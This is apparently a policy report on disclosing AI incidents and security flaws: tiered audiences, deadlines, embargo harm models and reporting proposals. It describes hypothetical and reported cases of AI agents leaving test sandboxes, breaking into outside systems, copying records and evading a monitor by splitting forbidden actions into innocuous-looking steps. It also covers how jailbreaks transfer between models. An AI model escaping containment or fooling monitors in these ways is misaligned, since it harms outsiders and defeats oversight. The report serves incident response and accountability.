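| Kind of fact | In the sandbox case | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That the event happened | An agent left a test environment on 3 March | Usually almost none |
| Consequences | It copied one firm's customer records, and the developer took 70 days to notice | Little, though a slow discovery suggests weak monitoring |
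| Class of weakness | An engineer had misconfigured the gateway to the internet | Some, because it suggests where to look |
| Affected component | The gateway's make, version and faulty setting | A lot, while other companies still use that setting |
| Steps that reproduce it | The commands the agent typed | The most, because they save the attacker the work |

To hold the developer to account, people need to know what the agent did, whom it harmed, when staff first had a warning, when they told the firm and what they have changed since. The first three rows, with dates, cover nearly all of that. For example, people can see that OpenAI was slow to report its agent's exploit of the Medicare portal without knowing which flaw the agent used.

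Some details that readers need could also help attackers. The prompt that OpenAI left out of its Hugging Face report, for example, might help someone repeat the attack. OpenAI could have published the part that set limits, or asked its outside investigators to confirm what was in the rest. The name of a test environment's supplier matters for accountability but could also guide an attacker, so a developer could reasonably withhold it until the developer has closed the connection. Neither case justifies withholding the dates.

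Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for security flaws, already separates facts in roughly this way. Willis (2025) announced in July that the team would publish the maker, the product and the relevant dates within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details. Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page lists, for instance, a flaw in Apple's "macOS Frameworks" that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis calls such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". This claim is more plausible for macOS, which contains an enormous amount of code, than for a small program in which an attacker could check every line.

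### When existence is a clue

Weaknesses in cryptography, which keeps messages and bank logins private, are harder to sort this way. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) did not say which systems were affected, but it told operators of sensitive government networks which methods to find and remove.

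The same day, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared that list with the methods the agency still accepted and inferred which family of algorithms was probably weak. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed this. Whether or not the inference is right, officials can hardly tell people what to replace without hinting at where the weakness is.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptographic weaknesses that their researchers had separately found while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The statement does not name any algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the findings do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.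 Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Even disclosing this much helps an attacker. A mathematician who knows that a weakness exists has a reason to keep looking after months of failure, and the success of two separate companies suggests that a third could succeed too. But without disclosure, defenders would have had no reason to hurry. Engineers cannot patch a weakness in the underlying mathematics, so every organisation that uses an affected method has to replace it, and they could not all do that in secret.

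Withholding the methods is easier to defend than withholding the dates. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this. An exact date might reveal how long the work took or which model did it. The companies could avoid revealing either by saying only that they told the government within a week of discovery, if that is true.

The secrecy also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Soghoian reports that the experts who knew the details were apparently sworn to secrecy, so everyone else had to rely on hints. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading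 too much into the advisories. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline.

Knodel (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. A group of cryptographers had formed to give measured advice, and announcing the group set off speculation about a catastrophe. But Knodel was writing mainly about a different result, which Anthropic published on 30 November and the group judged no practical threat. Waiting made sense in that case because the group was about to publish its analysis, whereas the companies have given no date for publishing the findings they are still withholding.

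The companies and the government disclosed selectively, deciding case by case what to release. No published rule limited the delay, whereas one does when a listed company postpones a filing on national security grounds. The government also had a conflict of interest, because the NSA both breaks and protects codes. The US has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws that the government finds, but Soghoian considers it tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics. In this case the NSA acted as a defender and urged people to replace the weak methods.

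Anthropic had been much more open in July about two other attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the findings and named both targets, a proposed digital signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in real use, so even the last two rows of the table were fairly safe to publish.

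### Private notice with a deadline

Security researchers handle repairable flaws through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. For example, a researcher might find a flaw in gateway software that thousands of companies use.

1. The researcher privately sends the software's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. Both keep it secret under an embargo while the maker works on a repair.
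3. The maker releases an update, and customers install it.
4. The researcher publishes the details, so that customers can check their own systems and other programmers can avoid the mistake.

Many researchers also set a deadline at the start. If it passes without a repair, they publish anyway.

If no date is set for publishing a flaw, the software's maker may put off repairing it, because its customers suffer most of the damage from a break-in. In a theoretical model, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008) found that a software maker left to itself will release a repair later than would be best for society. In a study of real companies, Arora, Telang and two other colleagues (2010) found that disclosure raised the chance that a maker would release a repair at any given moment by a factor of nearly 2.5. For a company with a 2% chance of releasing a repair on any given day, that would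 mean a chance of about 5%, and an average wait of 20 days instead of 50.

Project Zero has used disclosure deadlines for years. Around the start of 2020, it reported that vendors had fixed 97.7% of the flaws within its 90-day limit, according to Security Magazine. The figure has no comparison group, and it does not show how a small vendor would respond, because many of the recipients were large companies with security staff.

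Project Zero tightened its policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A separate Google policy allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to Project Zero's *90+30 policy* page. The team can still make rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

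Under its old policy, Project Zero gave customers 30 days to install a fix before it published the details of the flaw. The team dropped this period because attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix itself, by comparing the software before and after the update. Language models have made this so quick that Silvanovich treats the time from fix to attack as roughly zero. Withholding the details for another month would mostly give customers a false sense of safety.

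Software makers raised some good objections to a strict deadline. It could lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reports before more dangerous ones from other sources, and makers that could not meet it might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline gradually.

### What the older research found

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy while many programmers favour openness. He asked how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Disclosing troop movements mainly helps attackers, so armies hide them. Publishing the code of a widely used program may mainly help defenders, because attackers can study the program anyway, while outside programmers find and fix its mistakes. Facts that would greatly help both groups should go only to a limited circle of trusted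 recipients, which is the basic case for tiered disclosure.

In Swire's model, the value of hiding a defence also depends on how often attackers can try. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees the fall will walk around it. Hiding works badly when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. Anyone with an account can attack a public AI model this way. Outsiders can't easily probe a developer's internal test network, so a description of its layout would reveal much more that they couldn't find out for themselves.

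Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar (2006) used decoy computers to measure attacks directly. On average, public flaws with a patch attracted more attacks than flaws that were still secret or were public but unpatched. Attackers probably learned from the patches, since attacks spiked after a patch was released for a previously unknown flaw, then declined. When a flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks. The data are more than twenty years old, but they fit Project Zero's reason for dropping the extra 30 days.

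### Publish now or after the repair?

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that once attackers know about the gateway flaw, they cause damage *D* of $3 million a month until the maker repairs it. The repair takes *T* months. If the researcher publishes full details today, attackers know for the whole period, but customers can protect themselves and avoid a share *w* of the damage:

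Harm from publishing today = D × T × (1 − w)

If the researcher waits, harm occurs only in the months when attackers know the flaw anyway. Call the expected number of those months *E*:

Harm from waiting = D × E

For a one-month repair, E = p + (1 − p) × r/2, where *p* is the chance that attackers already know about the flaw and *r* is the chance that they find it during the month if they don't. The division by two assumes that discovery comes halfway through the month on average. For longer repairs, the same calculation runs month by month.

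| Repair time (*T*) | Attackers already know (*p*) | Monthly chance of discovery (*r*) | Damage a warning prevents (*w*) | Harm from publishing today | Harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 20% | 40% | $1.80 million | **$0.57 million** |
| 1 month | 60% | 20% | 40% | **$1.80 million** | $1.92 million |
| 1 month | 10% | 20% | 90% | **$0.30 million** | $0.57 million |
| 3 months | 10% | 20% | 40% | $5.40 million | **$3.07 million** |
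| 3 months | 10% | 60% | 40% | **$5.40 million** | $6.05 million |
| 1 month | 10% | 60% | 40% | $1.80 million | **$1.11 million** |

In the first row, waiting does less harm than publishing. Publishing becomes better if the chance that attackers already know rises above about 56%, if a warning would prevent more than 81% of the damage, or if the repair takes longer than a threshold between eight and nine months. If publication made the repair 2.5 times faster, the harm from publishing would fall from $1.80 million to $0.72 million, which is still more than the harm from waiting.

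The last three rows correspond to the change in Project Zero's policy. If AI triples the monthly chance of discovery from 20% to 60%, a three-month embargo does more harm than immediate publication, but a one-month embargo still does less. Faster attackers are therefore primarily a reason to speed up repairs, rather than to publish everything at once.

Real values for these inputs are hard to find. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) estimated that someone else independently found at least 15 to 20% of the flaws in their data within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND (2017) studied a private collection of secret flaws and put the figure at about 5.7% a year. Both estimates predate AI that can search for flaws by itself. Silvanovich says the risk of rediscovery has risen but gives no number.

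The model also leaves out damage to customers who haven't installed the repair after its release, and it includes only full publication or silence. The researcher could instead tell customers today to restrict the gateway, without saying why. If that warning prevented 30% of the damage and didn't help attackers, the expected harm in the first row would fall to $0.40 million, less than under either other choice. But if the warning doubled the attackers' monthly chance of finding the flaw to 40%, the harm would be $0.59 million, slightly more than if the researcher said nothing.

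The December warning about cryptography is a reasonable bet on these terms. Many organisations will need a long time to replace the weak methods, so attackers may well find the weaknesses before everyone has finished. Defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works. But no warning can protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

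### Thousands of reported flaws

People who set deadlines assume that somebody has time to make the repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws found with AI. VulnCheck, a security firm critical of the project, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

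That percentage probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because some reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger recording it. But even a small risk per flaw adds up. If attackers had a 1% chance of finding each of the 4,866 flaws in a given month, they would find about 49 that month.

Applying a strict 90-day limit to such a backlog could release details of thousands of unrepaired flaws. The threat of publication can push a large company to assign more engineers, but a volunteer who maintains a free program has none to assign. Reports with a tested repair would help that volunteer more than a shorter deadline. Volume is also a problem for Project Zero, which now finds several flaws a week in some products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

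The ledger's totals, for example, help accountability more than they help attackers. Attackers already assume that software contains unrepaired flaws, but the public could not otherwise have known how far repairs lagged behind AI's discoveries.

### Weaknesses in a model's behaviour

The developer can repair the gateway in the sandbox case like any other software. It can't repair an agent's tendency to look for a way out of an impossible task in the same way, because no line of code contains that tendency. Training can make the behavior less frequent, but the developer may not be able to remove the tendency or prove that it is gone.

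A partial repair protects much less against an attacker who keeps trying than against one who tries once. Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts, and retraining cuts that to 0.1%. Someone who tries it 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Publishing the exact jailbreak after such a repair could therefore still do considerable harm.

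A weakness can also recur in models from other companies, which often train on similar data with similar methods. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on openly available models and then tried them on commercial ones. The jailbreaks worked for up to 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are obsolete, but the gap between them shows that a developer can't assume it knows whether its rivals' models share a weakness. It has to warn them privately so that they can test for it, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement between developers covers such warnings. Anyone who has downloaded a model with open weights can also keep using the old version after its developer fixes the weakness.

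Sorting by attacker value also needs adjusting for language models. An attacker who knows only the class of weakness in ordinary software still has a lot of technical work to do, but a plain description of what makes a language model misbehave may be all an attacker needs to type. Developers would then have to publish the result without the trigger, for example that a model ignored its limits in 3% of test runs.

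If a weakness can't be fully repaired, an embargo that lasts until it is could last forever. A developer could instead set a date for publishing what the model did and how often. It could decide separately, at fixed intervals, whether the steps that trigger the behavior are still too dangerous to release.

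## Which audience needs which facts, and when

A developer that keeps a dangerous trigger from the public may still need to give it to a rival whose model has the same weakness. Four sets of proposals on who should get which facts differ on near misses and on which developers should be warned. Their main recommendations include no deadline for telling affected outsiders.

### Four proposals for dividing the facts

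*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts facts by who should receive them. Only government would learn how a developer builds its models, including its current training runs and the location of its data centres. Government, other developers and independent experts would all learn about incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. An incident report would describe what the agent did but leave out the model's architecture and training data. Other developers might get a version without names, while officials who can keep the report secure would get the names.

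Under Kolt and colleagues' plan, only developers that contribute reports would receive them. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues admit that some facts fit both of their categories, because an account of how a developer aligns its model can also reveal what the model can do. They leave open whether officials should hear about an incident before other developers.

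Wei and Heim set out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make, rather than proposing a single system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The goal shapes many of the other choices, such as whether a regulator should receive the reports. For severe incidents, they suggest a short compulsory report soon after discovery, which the developer can correct and extend later.

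The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep compulsory reports to authorities separate from voluntary exchange between companies, and warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to reporting duties. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already exchange information under a 2025 agreement. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and planned a trial with companies outside the Forum. The four developers with incidents at Irregular all belong to the Forum, so they had a channel for warning one another, but they announced those incidents separately over seven weeks.

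GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, proposes the most demanding requirements for developers. It recommends requiring them to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve and require better ways to trace an action to a particular agent. (Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it when it announced the break-in.) Governments would also try out safe harbours for early, candid reports, check that developers make repairs, and ensure that the lessons reach the whole industry.

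| Question | Kolt and colleagues | Wei and Heim | Frontier Model Forum | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears about near misses? | Government, participating developers and experts | Depends on the system; self-reports should not lead to punishment | Mostly participants in voluntary exchanges | Authorities, by law |
| Which developers receive warnings? | Those that contribute | Depends on the system | Members, with plans to add others | The whole industry |
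| What protects a company that reports? | No names in some reports to peers; possible legal safe harbour | Clear rules on liability and confidentiality | Limits on how recipients use the facts | Trial safe harbours |
| Who checks the company's account? | Possibly approved auditors | Depends on the system's goal | No set outside check | Independent investigators, for serious cases |
| What happens to affected outsiders? | No tier for them | They are mainly a source of reports | The developer may involve them in its response | Not among the seven recommendations |

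Sharing only with contributors works well for research findings, but urgent warnings should also reach developers that don't contribute. If one of these developers runs agents behind a faulty gateway and isn't warned, the harm falls on the next organisation its agents break into. A warning can also prompt other companies to search their own records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's break-in, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

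A flaw in another company's gateway software may also fall outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which covers weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The planned Shared AI Findings Exchange could provide a second channel (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). But the gateway's maker has a list of its customers, so it can probably reach the people affected faster than either group.

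Competition law seems a weaker obstacle than companies once suggested. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

### One incident from hour 0 to month 12

In a new version of the sandbox case, a large developer, listed on Nasdaq and signed up to the EU's Code of Practice, is testing an unreleased agent. Its gateway software has a flaw, and at least four other developers use the same product. The agent gets through the gateway, finds a freight company's password in a public file, logs in to the company's server and copies 40,000 customer records. Some of those customers live in Germany and some in California.

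An automatic alert fires at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027. That is hour 0, whether or not anybody reads the alert. The responders stop the run by 9.30, then preserve the logs, the agent's instructions, the gateway settings and a copy of the model, because an investigator will need all four. At 1 pm they match the server to the freight company, and at 3 pm an engineer calls the company's security team.

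The developer tells its board about the incident by Tuesday morning. It gives the gateway's maker the full details of the attack the same day, because only the maker can repair the software. On Wednesday it warns the other developers to restrict their gateways. Regulators get a short notice by Thursday, and the public gets one the following Monday. The maker releases its repair on 30 March, and the developer publishes the technical details.

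The developer updates the EU's AI Office every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 30 March, its final report is due by 29 May. On 1 March 2028, an outside investigator checks whether the developer made the changes it promised and reviews anything still secret. The evidence should remain available after that review. The EU code requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute.

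Deadlines in the table run from the alert unless the entry gives another starting point. "Law" marks what an existing rule requires, "code" marks a promise under the EU's voluntary code, and "proposed" marks a recommendation that no current rule clearly requires.

| Audience | Facts | Deadline | Withheld, and why | Withholding ends | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | Logs, commands, stolen passwords, all earlier alerts | 30 minutes | Contents of the customer records, because reading them adds to the intrusion | If the freight company agrees | Proposed |
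| All staff | An agent got out; what task it had; which kinds of test to pause | 2 days | The flaw and the freight company's name, because a leak could hurt others | Flaw: at repair, or 60 days after the maker hears. Name: if the company agrees | Proposed |
| Board | Severity, what nobody knows yet, whether tests continue | 24 hours | Commands and passwords, which directors don't need | When a director asks for the commands; passwords stay secret | Law: a reporting system. Proposed: the rest |
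| Affected outsider | What the agent reached, copied and changed; when; how it logged in | On identifying the owner, within 24 hours | The gateway flaw, because the freight company doesn't use that gateway | At repair, or after 60 days | Proposed |
| Regulator | Dates, model, systems reached, gateway supplier; later the cause | 72 hours for a first notice | The working attack, because a stolen copy would help attackers | When an investigator needs it and can store it safely | Code: 5 days, updates, final report. Proposed: 72 hours |
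| Other developers | Which gateway to restrict; what to look for in their logs | 2 days | The attack steps and the freight company's name | Steps: at repair, or after 60 days. Name: if the company agrees | Proposed |
| Investors | Likely effect on the business | With the public notice, or 4 business days after finding a reportable incident material, if sooner | Technical details that would impede repairs | With the public's | Law: a filing, if the cyber rule applies. Proposed: the rest |
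| Public | What happened, all key dates, kind of data, what remains unknown | 7 days, or at once if the news leaks | The flaw and the freight company's name | Flaw: at repair, or after 60 days. Name: if the company agrees | Proposed |

Existing law requires very little of this. Nobody was hurt, so the incident probably falls below the threshold that California, New York and Illinois share. A 72-hour notice would match the deadline in New York and Illinois, so the developer could use one form for every regulator. Google's Project Zero will apply the same 60-day limit to flaws it reports from February 2027.

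The seven days before the public notice give the freight company time to change its passwords and the other developers time to restrict their gateways. A developer that wants more time should need a regulator's written agreement, and should later publish how long the extra delay lasted. Otherwise, developers could easily put off the notice until their lawyers are ready. The developer should also stop all staff who know about the incident from trading its shares until the notice is out.

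### Notice before the cause is known

The freight company needs to change a password, look for damage and warn its customers, and it can do all three without knowing why the gateway failed. Understanding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies.

Data-breach law already lets organisations report an incident before they can fully explain it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must normally tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach. It must describe the breach, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences and its response. If it doesn't have all of this in time, it can send the rest in phases. It must also tell the people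 affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

Once the engineer calls at 3 pm on Monday, the freight company has until 3 pm on Thursday to notify the authority in Germany. In California, it has 30 days to tell affected residents, with some exceptions. But these laws put the main duty on the organisation that held the data, because legislators had little reason to expect an intruder to report the breach. If the developer waited 29 days to call, as OpenAI did with Services Australia, the freight company's European deadline would be 2 April. Its customers would have gone a month without a warning, even though the company had not missed a deadline.

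The GDPR's rule for contractors is a closer model for the developer's duty. A company that processes data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, because the client can't act on a breach it doesn't know about. The developer is in a similar position, even though it never had permission to hold the data.

Early notice will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a false alarm costs the freight company $20,000 in staff time, while waiting a week after a real break-in causes $500,000 of avoidable harm. If *p* is the chance that the agent really got in, calling at once is better when

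p × $500,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

which is true whenever *p* is above about 4%. The freight company's 40,000 customers should hear at a higher level of certainty, since a false alarm would worry all of them and some would take the next warning less seriously.

Some evidence suggests that breach reporting reduces harm. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumers made on average 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, and the effect may come from companies improving their security rather than from victims acting sooner. Kesari also found that where state laws exempted encrypted data, companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. An exemption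 for AI incidents "without evidence of misuse" could fail in the same way, because it would also cover developers that hadn't looked for misuse.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. A useful first notice would name an engineer the freight company can reach at any hour and state whether the developer still holds the copied records. It would also leave the company free to tell its customers, its insurer and the police. If the developer can't identify the server's owner within 24 hours, it should ask the hosting company or the national cybersecurity agency to pass the message on.

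### A near miss, and a weakness that nobody can repair

Suppose instead that a monitor cuts the connection just after the agent gets through the gateway, before it reaches anyone else's system. The freight company no longer needs to be notified, but the other developers need their warning just as quickly because their gateways are still open.

The four proposals differ most on what to tell the regulator in this case. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that ratio held, a developer with four harmful incidents a year would have 1,200 near misses, or more than three a day. The Forum is right that a regulator could not study each one. But an agent that gets past a barrier built to contain it is a much stronger warning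 than one that tries a blocked web address. A reasonable compromise is to require individual reports when an agent gets past a barrier, and regular totals for other near misses.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) supports this broader approach. It argues that reporting should depend on how much an event would teach government and the public, and that a light reporting duty can cover more kinds of event than a heavy one. It also supports longer deadlines for many incidents. Fifteen days seems enough for a near miss like this one, since no outsider is waiting for help.

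In another version, the gateway works properly, but the agent gets out because it has learned to split a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless to the monitor. Several companies' models do the same, and retraining makes the behaviour rarer but does not eliminate it. Since there is no fix to wait for, the developer publishes what the agent did but withholds the pattern that triggers it.

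| Audience | Near miss with no outsider | Weakness that nobody can fully repair |
|---|---|---|
| Responders | No change | They keep watching after the run ends, because another agent may do the same |
| All staff | No change | They get lasting limits on which tasks agents may do unattended |
| Board | 7 days instead of 24 hours | It must also decide whether to keep using the model |
| Affected outsider | No notice | It also hears that the same thing could happen again |
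| Regulator | 15 days for the first report | It gets the trigger and test results as soon as it can store them safely |
| Other developers | No change | They get the trigger within 2 days, for safety tests only |
| Investors | Usually no separate notice | They may need a separate disclosure if the weakness threatens sales |
| Public | An entry in a six-monthly report; details of the flaw after its repair | By day 60, it learns what the model did and how often; the trigger stays secret, subject to review every 6 months |

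Giving rivals the trigger so early is risky because any of them could leak it, but they need it to test their own models. At month 12, an outsider who has read the withheld material should say publicly whether the reasons for keeping it secret still hold.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) offers a precedent for sorting facts by audience. It describes a three-tier scheme for sharing the results of biological safety tests, based partly on what the public should see. Once disclosed, knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't be withdrawn.

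### Would fewer tiers work better?

A developer that reports to eight audiences has to write and check eight messages, which takes time. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. A developer with a list that long could take days to telephone the freight company.

The schedule limits the delay by running all the early deadlines from the same alert, so no audience has to wait for another's message. The developer can also save time by keeping one incident record and marking in advance which entries go to whom. Regulators could help by sharing a single point of contact. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes one report of an oil spill, railway accident or other emergency and passes it to the agencies concerned. Staff who are not working to stop the agent should fill in the forms.

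Tiers cannot keep a widely known fact secret, but they make the attack itself less likely to leak. Suppose each person who knows a fact has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in the first week. If 25 people have the working attack, the chance that it leaks is about 12%. If all 2,000 employees received the full report, a leak of the attack would be almost certain. If all 2,000 are told only that an agent got out, somebody will almost certainly tell a journalist, but the public would have learned this within days anyway. The developer should therefore write its public notice before it tells its staff, so that it can publish within the hour.

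A single prompt public report has several advantages. Everyone can see whether the developer met its deadline. No rival or large shareholder hears first, and small companies outside the Forum get the same facts as its members. Public discussion can also improve an investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face break-in, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked many of the questions that officials needed answered.

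In the main case, though, a single report that included the gateway flaw would tell attackers how to get through four other developers' gateways before the maker had repaired them. If the report left the flaw out, the developer would have to warn the other four privately, and so would be using tiers again. The freight company would also learn about its stolen records at the same time as everyone who might want to buy them.

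Many incidents don't involve a flaw that anyone else shares. If the freight company already knew what had happened and the gateway fault affected only this developer, most of the reasons for separate reports would no longer apply. One public account on Thursday could then serve regulators, rivals, investors and everyone else.
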